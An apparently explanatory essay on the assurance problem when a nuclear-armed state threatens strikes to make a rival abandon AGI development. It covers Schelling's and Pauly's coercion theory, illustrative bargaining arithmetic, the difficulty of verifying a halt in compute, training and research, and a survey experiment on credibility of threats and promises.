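# The assurance problem when coercing a rival to abandon AGI development

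## The demand to stop AGI development and the two beliefs it depends on

Coercion is the use of threats to change what another state does. For a threat to work, the threatened state has to expect that giving in will spare it from punishment. Political scientists call the stated or implied promise to spare it "coercive assurance", and the assurance problem is the difficulty of making that promise believable. The problem arises wherever states threaten each other. A demand to abandon artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be a difficult case because the state that obeyed might be unable to prove that it had.

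Suppose a nuclear-armed state is well behind in AI, and its intelligence services think the leading state is about a year from AGI. Its government privately tells the leading state to stop the work within sixty days or have its data centres struck. It keeps its nuclear weapons in reserve in case the leading state retaliates. The leading state could order its laboratories to close the next morning, but it would then have to show that all of them had closed, including any its rival didn't know about. It would also want some reason to think that it would not be struck anyway. The state that makes such a threat is the coercer, and the state that receives it is the target.

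The coercer would be acting out of fear for its own nuclear deterrent. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe the worst case, in which the first country with AGI uses it to disable a rival's nuclear weapons and then dictates terms. They are unsure AGI could do this, because seawater limits what sensors can detect from a submarine and the weapons are not connected to computer networks. The political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical. He argues that AGI is unlikely to make possible either a reliable disarming strike or a perfect missile defence, in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends more on what leaders believe about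 AGI than on how fast it arrives or what it can do. A coercer that was wrong about the danger could therefore still intend to carry out its threat.

Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes come close to national survival, which is why the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Ukraine. A state that expects to lose its deterrent may well think the stakes are that high. But Fearon notes that a nuclear-armed target can respond to coercion by creating nuclear risk of its own if the matter is important enough to it. The assurance problem arises once the target believes the threat.

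### The promise inside a threat

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguishes coercion from brute force. A missile can destroy a data centre whatever the target's government decides, so brute force requires no promise to that government. But brute force can only accomplish things that require no cooperation, and ending a national research effort requires a good deal of it. Brute force may also be infeasible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A coercer in that position has to make the target end its own research.

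In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, Schelling divides coercion into deterrence, which uses a threat to keep an adversary from starting something, and compellence, which uses a threat to make the adversary do something or stop doing it. Both also need a promise not to carry out the threat if the adversary complies. "One more step and I shoot" can deter only if it carries the implied assurance "And if you stop I won't," because someone who will be shot either way has no reason to stop.

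Under deterrence, every day that the adversary stays back and nobody shoots confirms the promise not to shoot, but a compellent promise has no such record. In Schelling's example of an order to move back a mile, the side that retreats has to believe in advance that the shooting will not follow and that it will not be told to move back a second mile. A target that gave up AGI would face any further demands from a weaker position than before, if AGI is worth anything close to what both sides suppose.

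Telling a state to stop work already under way is much like compellence, and Schelling explains why some of these demands are worse than others. U-2 spy plane flights are discrete events, so "none at all" is a clear instruction. Support for insurgents is complex, ill defined and hard to observe or attribute, so even "none at all" leaves room for argument. AI research looks much more like support for insurgents than like U-2 flights.

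A compellent threat needs a deadline long enough to make compliance possible but short enough to make it necessary. Sixty days is ample time to switch off computers but probably far too little to set up inspections of a national AI industry. The target must also not start again after it stops. Schelling says that when compliance means giving up an activity for good, the coercer needs a pledge, a guarantee or a hostage, or else a threat that it can repeat. He cites Lord Portal's account of the British bombing of Arab tribesmen's villages, where the terms included human hostages, partly so that the British could enforce good behaviour later without bombing again. A repeatable threat suits the coercer, but it leaves the target under permanent threat of missile attack.

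### The two beliefs

The demand therefore succeeds only if the coercing government believes that the target has stopped and the target government believes that stopping ends the threat.

Scholars of coercion usually write about the second belief. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, say a coercer needs both a credible threat to punish defiance and a credible promise of restraint after compliance. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Reid Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), gives the same two conditions, in which punishment depends on noncompliance and restraint on compliance. Both conditions require the coercer to be able to tell compliance from noncompliance.

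The coercer's promise not to attack if the target stops also fails when the coercer cannot tell whether the target has stopped, even if the promise is sincere. If its intelligence on the target's laboratories looks the same whether or not they have closed, the coercer can attack regardless, hold off regardless, or guess. In the first two cases, the target gains nothing by stopping, because stopping does not change whether it is attacked. If the coercer guesses with even odds, the target faces a one-in-two risk of attack whether it stops or continues, and by continuing it may at least end up with AGI. The coercer can then promise only not to attack if it believes the target has stopped, and the target has no way to influence that belief.

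Verification, which gives one state justified confidence that another is keeping to a rule, would supply that influence. It need not be perfect. If the evidence made an attack much more likely after cheating than after compliance, the target would again have a reason to comply. But a project that inspectors missed would leave the coercer exposed, and a false alarm could lead it to attack a state that had complied. Promises need not be perfect either. According to *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book, every concession includes a bet, and targets will accept a larger risk of being punished after complying when the punishment for defiance would be more severe.

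*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because it sees no obvious threshold for launching an attack. The essay criticizes mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal to deter AGI projects by threatening sabotage, but the same doubt applies to a demand that a rival stop AGI development. Establishing that a rival has stopped everywhere should be harder than establishing that it is making progress somewhere.

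The second belief can also fail on its own, because a coercer with excellent evidence of a halt might still attack or make another demand. Pauly's "assurance dilemma" is that steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise of restraint less believable. Efforts to secure the first belief can also damage the second. Pauly writes that targets worry that conceding will reveal new information and invite further threats. For example, if a target gives inspectors a complete list of its data centres, the coercer could use that list to choose where to bomb.

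### What frontier AI consists of

How attainable the first belief is depends on what there is to inspect. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. To build such a system, a developer collects a very large amount of data, mostly text, images and computer code, and installs many thousands of specialised chips in data centres, industrial buildings with heavy supplies of electricity and cooling. Researchers write algorithms, the procedures by which the chips process the data and adjust the model step by step. A large training run can last for months and produces a set of model weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Copying that file to other chips is enough to run the model there.

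Large data centres are easy to see in satellite pictures, as are their power lines and cooling equipment. Chips are made in a few very expensive factories and leave a trail of sales and shipments, but they are small, and once delivered they will fit in any warehouse with enough power. Companies also rent out computing power over the internet, so a project in one country can run on chips that someone else owns in another. Analysts use "declared compute" to mean chips and data centres that the target has disclosed to inspectors, and "hidden compute" to mean any that inspectors do not know about or cannot locate.

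Researchers leave traces of another kind, in payrolls, travel and publications, or in a sudden lack of publications, but their knowledge leaves no trace. Data, algorithms and weights are information, and a person can carry a large model's weights out of a building on a few storage drives. A thief or a cheating government still needs chips to use them, which is the main reason verification proposals concentrate on hardware.

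Mueller's list of what a state might attack to slow a rival's AI is much the same: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models and the people involved. The coercer could threaten nearly all of these but inspect rather fewer of them.

Enriched uranium is the usual comparison, but unlike a model, it is a physical material. Inspectors can weigh it, sample it, compare the amount present with the records, and put a tamper-evident seal on its container. Making more requires specialised facilities. Removing uranium from a store leaves a shortfall, whereas copying a model leaves the original unchanged, and no measurement of the original will reveal how many copies exist.

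Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, add a political difference between nuclear technology and AI. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, so inspectors at a power station learn little about the rest of a country's military strength. AI is used throughout the civilian economy and the armed forces, so inspectors with enough access to check a rule might also obtain algorithms, training data and military plans. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control. Their argument is chiefly about the difficulty of distinguishing military AI from civilian AI. A demand to stop all frontier development would partly avoid that difficulty because it would make no exception for civilian projects, but inspectors would then have to distinguish the development of new models from the everyday running of old ones in the same buildings. Vaynman and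 Volpe also expect AI breakthroughs to stay fairly visible because private companies have commercial reasons to publicise them, but a government that was cheating under threat of attack would have a strong reason to stop companies from doing so.

### What a halt could mean

The demand to "stop developing AGI" is still too vague for anyone to follow or check. The editors of Kreps and colleagues' collection let each contributor define AGI, and the definitions differ. Mueller's requires a capacity for autonomous self-improvement, while Goldstein and Salib use the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A developer may not know beforehand which training run will produce a system that meets either definition. A workable demand therefore has to name the activities that must stop. Here, "halt" means any stop to the development of more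 capable frontier AI, though its exact scope still has to be decided.

A ban on new data centres would be the easiest version of the demand to check. Building a large data centre takes a long time and is visible from above, although a small site or a hall inside an existing factory would be harder to detect. The ban would allow every existing data centre to keep operating.

A ban on large training runs would naturally be written as a limit on computation, measured in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. Verifying compliance requires knowing what the chips are doing as well as where they are, and from outside, a data centre training a new model may look much like one running existing models for customers. Inspectors would need access to the site or trustworthy records from the machines. They would also have to watch for developers who split one run into several smaller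 ones or moved it to undeclared chips.

A ban on capability research, meaning work on better algorithms and methods, is even harder because much of that work is thinking, writing code and running experiments far smaller than a frontier training run. This research also undermines the other limits over time. If researchers find a way to reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation, a FLOP ceiling that once kept training runs safely short of AGI no longer does.

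The surrender or deletion of existing models is the hardest demand to verify. The target could wipe its drives in front of inspectors or hand over the weights, but neither act would show that no other copy existed. A hidden copy would matter to the coercer because it would shorten the resumption time, which is the time a state that has halted development would need to return to where it stopped. A target that has kept its weights, chips and research staff might need only days.

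The demands that are easiest for the target to prove it has met remove the least danger. A government that believes its rival is a year from AGI will not feel safe because the rival has stopped building data centres. It will be inclined to make wider demands, even though compliance with those is hardest to prove. Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, warns that powerful coercers tend to demand more and that asking for too much can doom diplomacy. Pauly means demands that the target would never accept. With AI, the target could also accept demands and be unable to show that it has met them.

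### Has anyone made such a demand?

As of late September 2026, no public report had surfaced of a government telling another to stop AI development or face attack, though such a threat could have been made privately. Shortly before their summit that month, the United States and China both rejected even a voluntary slowdown, as *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports, and calls for one were seen in China as an American attempt to keep a lead. The summit did lead to talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on a new dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange then planned for November at the latest, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. President Trump nevertheless ruled out closer cooperation, and *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) gives his reason: "When you're leading,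 you don't open it up to each other." Inspections would require much more openness than the cooperation he rejected, though nobody was threatening the United States when he said this.

The evidence on whether such a demand could succeed is indirect, and comes from theories of bargaining, survey experiments, the record of other threats, and technical work on what inspectors could detect. The closest historical precedents are attempts to coerce states into giving up nuclear weapons programmes. Pauly counts at least twenty-one occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to uphold the nonproliferation regime. He told Edel-Hänni, for the profile *Reid Pauly* (2018), that he chose these programmes because they should be the hardest cases for credible assurance, so whatever works there ought to work elsewhere. That is a fair argument about the second belief, since a government asked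 to give up AGI would have much the same fears as one asked to give up nuclear weapons. It is much weaker for the first, because inspectors in the nuclear cases could measure a physical material, uranium.

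## Bargaining theory: when a target gains by complying

In the usual model of coercion, the coercer makes a threat, the target concedes or defies, and the coercer then chooses whether to punish only if the target has defied. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) adds that the coercer also makes this choice after a concession. A target that foresees this will take it into account before responding to the threat.

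Theorists left out the branch in which a coercer punishes a target that has complied, because the coercer would spend money and weapons, and perhaps lose lives, when it already had what it wanted. Pauly objects that this reasoning treats the coercer as a single actor with stable preferences and full control of events. Practitioners neglect the branch as well. *When Do Threats Work?* finds that American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

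A state ordered to stop its AGI work could comply or defy, and could be attacked in either case, so there are four possible outcomes. The best for the state would be to defy the demand and escape attack. The worst would be to close its laboratories and be attacked anyway, since it would have lost the programme and gained nothing. Complying is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of attack enough to outweigh the loss of the programme.

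### The target's odds

The numbers here are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let V be what the AI programme is worth to the target and P the harm that the threatened punishment would do. Let t be the probability of punishment if the target defies, and a the probability of punishment if it complies. A target that defies keeps V and expects to lose t × P. A target that complies gives up V and expects to lose a × P. Complying is the better choice when

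(t − a) × P > V

With V = 20, P = 100 and t = 0.3, complying reduces the expected harm by 25 if a is 0.05. That is more than the programme is worth, so the target should stop. If a is 0.15, the reduction is only 15, and the target should carry on. The threat is the same in both cases, and the target's answer changes at a = 0.10 only because of what it expects to happen after it complies.

Since only the gap between t and a matters, a coercer can make its threat more believable and still do worse. Suppose it moves missiles into range and gives its generals authority to fire, which raises t from 0.3 to 0.5. If the same steps raise a from 0.05 to 0.30, the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.20 and the target no longer has a reason to comply. This example illustrates Pauly's assurance dilemma. Stronger assurance can also come with a weaker threat. Pauly expects threats between states of similar strength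 to carry more assurance, because each can punish the other for breaking its word, and a nuclear-armed target certainly could. But fear of retaliation makes the coercer less likely to attack whether or not the target complies. If that fear halves the original probabilities, to 0.15 and 0.025, complying saves only 12.5 and the target defies.

Doubling P to 200 raises the highest tolerable a from 0.10 to 0.20. But if V were above 30 in the original example, the target would defy the coercer even if it trusted the coercer's promise completely, so neither inspections nor diplomacy would change its answer. V could easily be large, because it covers more than military power. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) observes that states negotiating over technology with both civilian and military uses do not want to limit the valuable civilian ones, and a halt on all frontier development would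 limit those along with the military ones.

The target could also pretend to comply while running a secret project. Suppose the project would preserve a quarter of the programme's value, which is 5. A cheating state runs the same 5% risk of attack as an honest one, plus some further chance that the coercer catches and punishes it. If that further chance is 0.10, cheating is worth 5 − 15 = −10, against −5 for honest compliance, so the target does better by complying honestly. If it is 0.05, cheating is worth 5 − 10 = −5, the same as honest compliance, and if it is lower, the target does better by cheating. The quarter is a guess, and a project that kept the weights and the best researchers might preserve more. If it preserved half of V, the further chance of being caught would have to exceed 0.10 to make honest compliance the better choice.

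### Why punishment may follow compliance

Pauly gives several reasons why a may be well above zero. The simplest is that the coercer is lying. It may have already decided on war and be using diplomacy as cover, as Japan did in 1941 when it kept negotiating with the United States after choosing to fight. A sixty-day ultimatum to close AI laboratories would also give the coercer sixty days to position its forces. Or it may see some benefit in punishing a state that has already complied, either to weaken it further or to make an example of it. In 1975 Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes on Cambodia even after it had released the crew of an American ship, the *Mayaguez*. A coercer that also wanted to stop AI projects in other countries might reason the same way.

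Pauly offers three remedies for a sincere coercer whose target has other reasons for fear. They cannot make an insincere coercer sincere, but they help the target tell sincere coercers from insincere ones, because a coercer determined to attack has little reason to accept the political drawbacks of reassurance.

Rivals usually have several disputes at once. If a coercer threatens the same punishment over two demands, a target that meets one can still be punished over the other, so it has little reason to meet either. Pauly calls such demands entangled and proposes giving each its own punishment, which the coercer can withhold separately. A new dispute can also become entangled with an earlier bargain. In 2023, Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of frozen oil revenue. Before Iran had drawn on any of the money, Hamas, which it supports, attacked Israel,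 and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again.

A coercer demanding an AI halt would have to say that strikes on data centres depended on the halt alone, and not on a border dispute, a hacking campaign or the target's treatment of an ally. The halt also includes several demands. If the coercer bans new data centres, large training runs and capability research, wants existing models deleted, and threatens to bomb over any of these, a target that can prove only that it has stopped building data centres and doing large training runs gains nothing from proving it. The coercer could instead reserve strikes for violations that inspectors can establish and threaten something milder, such as trade sanctions, for the rest. This would be better for the target, but it would attach the weakest threats to research and copied models, which would be most useful to a state a year from AGI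 that meant to cheat.

**Spoilers.** A coercer often recruits allies, or rallies opinion at home, to strengthen its threat. Each recruit with the power to punish the target must also be satisfied. Pauly ranks them by how much they want from the target. Those who want less than the main coercer will accept its bargain, while those who want more may wreck it. In 2017, for instance, the US Congress passed a law restricting the president's ability to lift sanctions on Russia, which made a White House promise of relief less credible. Pauly's remedy is to buy off, control or exclude potential spoilers where the target can see it.

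A deal to halt AI development would have many potential spoilers. Other states that are behind may be just as frightened as the coercer, and some could sabotage a data centre through its computer network without the target learning who was responsible. The coercer's own AI companies would profit from a rival's closure and might lobby to prolong it. Shutting other states out would make the halt harder to verify, because a target can rent chips abroad and inspectors would need cooperation from the countries that host those chips. Verification therefore requires a larger coalition than the one that could most credibly promise restraint.

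Changes of government add to the worry, since a successor may not honour the bargain. But the uncertainty caused by leadership transitions or unrest can also make arms control possible, according to the New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

Even a coercer that gives its assurances sincerely cannot be sure how it will react to what a concession reveals. Suppose the target declares its AI programme in order to close it, and the declaration shows that it was three months from AGI when the coercer had thought it was a year away. The coercer may decide that it asked for too little, or that a state capable of hiding so much must be hiding more. Pauly draws here on Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's "cheater's dilemma", in which admitting past wrongdoing strengthens the suspicion that more remains concealed. A target that foresees these reactions will not declare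 its programme.

The remedy is for the coercer to reveal what it knows first. A suspect is more likely to bargain once investigators have proved that they already know what a confession would tell them. This gives away little about large data centres, since both governments know that satellites can see them. But a list of the secret sites the coercer has found also shows the target which ones it has missed, and a dishonest target can then confess to exactly what is on the list. Sharing knowledge eases the target's fear of attack, but it makes a declaration that matches the list much weaker evidence that the target has stopped.

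### An honest target and a doubtful search

Pauly's reasons concern a coercer that breaks its promise or loses control over whether the promise is kept. Weak inspections can endanger an honest target even when neither happens.

Suppose the coercer initially sees a 30% chance that the target is hiding a project. Of 100 such targets, 30 would be cheating and 70 would be honest. Inspectors who find a hidden project 80% of the time would catch 24 of the cheats and miss 6, so 6 of the 76 targets with a clean result, or about 8%, would be cheating. Inspectors who find a hidden project only half the time would miss 15, so about 18% of their 85 clean results would be wrong. If the coercer attacks whenever it puts the chance of cheating above 10%, it will accept a clean result from the better inspectors but attack after one from the weaker inspectors, even if the target has closed all its laboratories.

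A 10% limit would make sense for a government that thought a surviving AGI project would be ten times as bad as an attack that was certain to end the project.

Suppose the 0.3 in the earlier example is the chance that the coercer is willing to use force at all. With the weaker inspectors, a willing coercer attacks even after a clean search, so an honest target faces the same 0.3 chance of attack as one that doesn't comply. The gap between t and a is then zero, so no punishment, however severe, can make complying worthwhile. The better inspectors remove the risk of attack after a clean search but may still raise false alarms. If they wrongly report a project at one honest target in six, the chance of a mistaken attack is 0.3 × 1/6, or 0.05, and the target should still comply.

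Leaving false alarms aside, this coercer would need inspectors who could find about 74% of hidden projects. Two independent searches that each find half of them would be just enough, since two clean results would lower the coercer's suspicion to 9.7%. But if both searches relied on electricity use, both would miss a site that drew too little power to attract notice, and the second search would add almost nothing.

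Discouraging the target from cheating takes much less. In the earlier example, a target that cheated did worse than an honest one if its total risk of attack was above 0.10. If the coercer would attack with probability 0.3 after discovering a hidden project, inspectors who found more than a third of such projects would raise the risk above 0.10, provided the coercer was prepared to accept their clean results. So a target can be better off being honest and still be unable to satisfy the coercer, whose 30% suspicion reflects its uncertainty about how much the target values a secret project.

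In *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that large shifts in power mostly come from decisions to invest in arms. When rivals can see those decisions perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters states from arming, and peace prevails. When rivals cannot, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

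The peaceful half of the result depends on the stronger state having time to act. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that a state that decides to build nuclear weapons may need many years to create the industry for them. A stronger state that knows of the decision can strike before the weapons exist, and can therefore deter the decision. A new data centre gives similar warning, but a better algorithm that runs on existing chips may give almost none. AGI might also arise without a decision to arm. If a commercial laboratory stumbled on it while trying to improve a product, the coercer would have had no decision to detect or deter, though the shift in power might be just as large.

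### Inspections that help an attacker

If hidden investment leads to war, inspections could help prevent it by revealing that investment. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse inspections because access that reveals whether a state is arming can also reveal how to defeat it.

In this model, one state might arm and another watches it. In each round, the watching state can either take a costly action, such as attacking or building up its own arms, or make an offer. The other state decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to arm in secret. A deal that relies on monitoring has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitors must be likely enough to detect secret arming that the monitored state would not gain by it. The security requirement is that what the monitors learn must not improve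 the watching state's military position so much that it would rather attack or build up than keep the deal.

The condition for deterring secret arming can be written as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The secret effort costs k and succeeds each round with probability λ, and success is worth G more to the cheat than punishment would be. The discount factor δ makes later gains count for less than immediate ones. The left-hand side is what the cheat could lose. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arms spending and conflict. The cheat forfeits its share of S if its arming is discovered, either because it succeeds or because monitors detect it first, which they do with probability τ. Deterring cheating requires a higher τ if the forbidden weapon is more powerful or can be built faster.

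Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring gave away no militarily useful information, two states could always make a deal, even over a decisive weapon that one of them could acquire quickly. With good enough monitoring, the watching state would learn of any cheating at once, so it would be no worse off than with no deal, and both states would save what they would have spent on arming and conflict. So even if AGI made the temptation to cheat overwhelming, its power alone would not rule out a deal. In their theory, a deal fails when the watching state needs more openness than the other state can safely allow.

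The gap between those two levels depends on what the deal forbids and where the forbidden activity happens. Inspectors need more intrusive access when an activity is small, quick, possible at many sites or similar to civilian work. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the nuclear explosive, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production requires a few large plants that work slowly. Weapons work can be done at many military bases and pass for tests of conventional explosives, so inspectors would need access to all those bases to check a ban on it. A ban on new AI data centres resembles the ban on production, and a ban on capability research resembles the ban on weapons work, except that the research doesn't need a military base.

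The danger of access also depends on what else inspectors would see. An open society whose relevant sites belong to civilian firms risks less than a secretive one whose army runs them. Commercial data centres look fairly safe to open by that standard, but inspectors might learn which halls serve the armed forces, which cooling plant the site depends on, and how the developer trains its AI models. An attacker could use the first two facts, while the third would help the coercer build AGI itself. The bargaining model covers that danger too, because the watching state can use what it learns to build up its own strength instead of attacking.

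Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical negotiations, including the failed attempt to settle the question of Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War. Two of their assumptions fit AI poorly. The first is that arming is not inherently hard to observe, because a state can always admit inspectors to enough of its territory. A target that rents computing power abroad could open every building in the country and still leave doubts. The second is that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never wrongly implicates an honest state. Their model therefore omits the risk of punishing an innocent target, which greatly worsened the target's odds above, so the prospects for an AI deal are probably worse than the model implies.

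### What the target loses by stopping first

So far, V has stood for a fixed loss that the target takes once. But if the coercer doesn't also stop developing AGI, it catches up and is better placed to demand further concessions, Schelling's "second mile".

Theorists call this a commitment problem. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), attributes it to the lack of an authority above states that can enforce their agreements. He gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to. Repeated dealings don't solve the problem, because the one who trusts wrongly does not survive to retaliate. States can often build trust by trading small favours over years, but if the first state to reach AGI could disarm the others, a state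 that had stopped in good faith might never be able to punish a betrayal.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several routes to war back to large, rapid shifts in power. He begins with two states dividing a territory worth 1, where fighting would destroy a fraction of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the challenger would win a war with probability 0.6 and fighting would destroy 20% of the territory. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the challenger and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the defender. If the defender hands over 0.48, the challenger has no reason to fight, and the defender keeps 0.52 instead of the 0.32 it could expect from war. Powell shows that with full information the defender does better by conceding than by fighting, however much it has to give up, as long as fighting would destroy some of the territory.

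If the concession itself raises the challenger's chance of winning a later war to 0.9, the challenger can then demand 0.72. That leaves the defender with 0.28, less than it would have had from fighting at the start. A defender that cares mainly about the years after the second demand should fight now. Both states would be better off if the challenger could bind itself never to make the second demand, but it cannot. Fearon calls this the problem of appeasement in a later paper on bargaining over things that confer bargaining power. His example is territory, which can support an army. AI capability would fit at least as well.

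The target adds future losses of this kind to V. With a at 0.05, complying saves 25 and the programme is worth 20, so an expected loss of more than 5 from later demands is enough to make the target defy. Pauly thinks the fear of immediate punishment usually takes priority, and states sometimes accept a bargain without being sure of its distant future. That seems right for economic sanctions, which a coercer can lift and reimpose. It is less reassuring when one side is giving up its lead in a technology that both expect to determine which of them is stronger.

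The target may also worry about its reputation. Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats* reports Barry Posen's argument that giving in to a compellent threat invites further predation, whereas a state that gives in to a deterrent threat has only stayed where it was. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models two rounds of demands by a coercer that does not know whether its target is "tough", with a low cost of fighting, or "weak", with a high one. In a single round, a weak target accepts any demand up to p + h, where p is the coercer's chance of winning a war and h is the weak target's cost of fighting. If a second round is likely, it accepts only up to p + h − δ(h − l), where l is the tough target's lower cost and δ is the present value of what is at stake in the second round. With p = 0.5, h = 0.3, l = 0.1 and δ = 0.8, the largest acceptable demand falls from 0.80 to 0.64. Refusing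 lets the weak target pass for tough and face a smaller demand later, so it refuses some demands it would otherwise accept.

Strength can make this worse for the coercer. Greater power supports threats but undermines promises of restraint, as *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues. Sechser (2010) adds in *Goliath's Curse* that strong coercers are more likely to underestimate how much giving in would damage a target's reputation, and so to offer too little in return. His example is Finland, which refused Stalin's demands for territory in 1939, fought for over three months and ended up ceding more than he had asked for. Sechser's remedy is to demand less or to compensate the target. Smaller demands are of little use to a coercer that thinks any remaining AGI project could be fatal to it. Compensation is more promising. The coercer could share the profits of existing AI systems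 or drop trade restrictions, either of which would offset part of what the target loses by stopping. Pauly objects that gifts do nothing about the target's suspicion that it will be attacked anyway.

A reciprocal halt deals with the shift in power more directly. If the coercer also stops, it does not catch up, so the expected loss from later demands shrinks. The target also has less reason to want AGI, because part of V was insurance against a rival getting there first. If that insurance accounted for 8 of V's original 20, the target would comply at any a below 0.18 instead of 0.10. Because the coercer is behind, it gives up less than the target, and it may prefer a world in which nobody has AGI.

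But the target now has to verify the coercer's halt, so hidden projects and revealing inspections become problems in both directions. Coe and Vaynman report similar results for a version of their model in which both states can arm and both submit to monitoring. A mutual freeze also leaves the target with the better models and probably the shorter resumption time. This advantage would give the target some protection, since it could respond to a broken promise by resuming development, but it would also be a constant worry to the coercer. If the coercer insists on having the models deleted to remove the advantage, the target loses its best means of holding the coercer to the bargain.

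Any such arrangement is harder to sustain the longer it has to last. Powell describes another route to war, in which a state compares the cost of deterring a threat indefinitely with the cost of trying to eliminate it. A coercer that had to keep inspectors in the field and missiles ready for decades might come to think an attack would cost less, even if the target had kept its word throughout. Cheap and reliable verification would make the arrangement less expensive to maintain, a benefit that the one-off calculations leave out.

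### What each side is assumed to know

Most of these models assume two governments, each acting as a single decision-maker and choosing rationally among a few options. Pauly's spoilers relax the first assumption. In Sechser's model, the target cannot make a counter-offer, and war is a single lottery that both states survive to face another round, which may not be true of nuclear powers. Coe and Vaynman treat arming as all or nothing, while an AI halt would have many degrees. All of these models are far too simple to predict what a rival would do on the sixtieth day.

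The most important assumption for AI is that each state knows roughly what is at stake for the other. Nobody knows what AGI would be worth, and the two governments might disagree widely. Suppose the target privately thinks that AGI is decades away and gives up its programme with little regret. A coercer that expects AGI within the year would see a state surrendering its most valuable asset at the first demand, and would naturally suspect that it had kept a copy. If the coercer's initial suspicion is 50% instead of 30%, its inspectors must be able to find 89% of hidden projects before it will accept a clean result. A coercer that values AGI more highly therefore has more reason to demand that the target abandon it, but is less likely to believe that the target has complied.

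## Survey experiments and counts of past threats

The bargaining examples used invented probabilities. To estimate real ones, researchers have mostly either asked people how they would respond to a threat or counted how governments responded to past threats. Neither group studied a demand to stop AI work.

### A fictional ultimatum over islands

For *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. They registered their hypotheses and design beforehand. Each respondent played a policy adviser in a fictional crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if the United States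 refuses. American experts in the scenario interpret "active measures" as provocations against US forces in the East China Sea.

The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 deal with Vietnam dividing the Paracel Islands, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for further concessions. Respondents then rated how likely China was to pressure US forces if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so later even if the United States gave in. They also chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

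| Change in the average answer | When China was the stronger side | When China had kept its earlier deal |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | about 0 |
| Belief in the promise of restraint (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Controlling for party, education, age and similar traits changes these figures only a little. The researchers estimate that a record of restraint made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

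So greater power made China's promise less believable, as the theory predicts, but still helped China get its way. The reason is the gap between t, the chance of punishment after defiance, and a, the chance of punishment after compliance. Chinese superiority raised the pressure that respondents expected after a refusal by 0.40 and the pressure they expected after a concession by 0.18, so the gap widened by 0.22. A good record didn't change the pressure expected after a refusal but lowered the pressure expected after a concession, which widened the gap by 0.34. In both cases, willingness to resist fell by roughly 0.85 of a point for each point that the gap widened. The bargaining model predicts this pattern, though each estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, so the fact that the two cases match so closely is partly luck.

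Power could raise belief in the threat that much because the median respondent thought China only "as likely as not" to follow through. The researchers point out that if a coercer's threat is already highly believable, more power may add little to it while still damaging the promise, and the target may then resist more. It is hard to say whether this would apply to a demand to stop AGI development. A target with its own nuclear weapons would have good reason to doubt the threat at first, so more power could still make it more believable. By the time the coercer has moved its missiles into range and set a date, the target may already believe the threat so strongly that more power would add little.

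Reversing the scale for the promise, so that it measures the pressure expected after a concession, also allows a rough comparison of the levels. Respondents facing a stronger China put the chance of pressure at 2.18 out of 4 if the United States refused and 2.19 if it gave in, although the second question covered a longer period. Since they expected about the same pressure either way, it is not surprising that the average adviser preferred to reject the demand.

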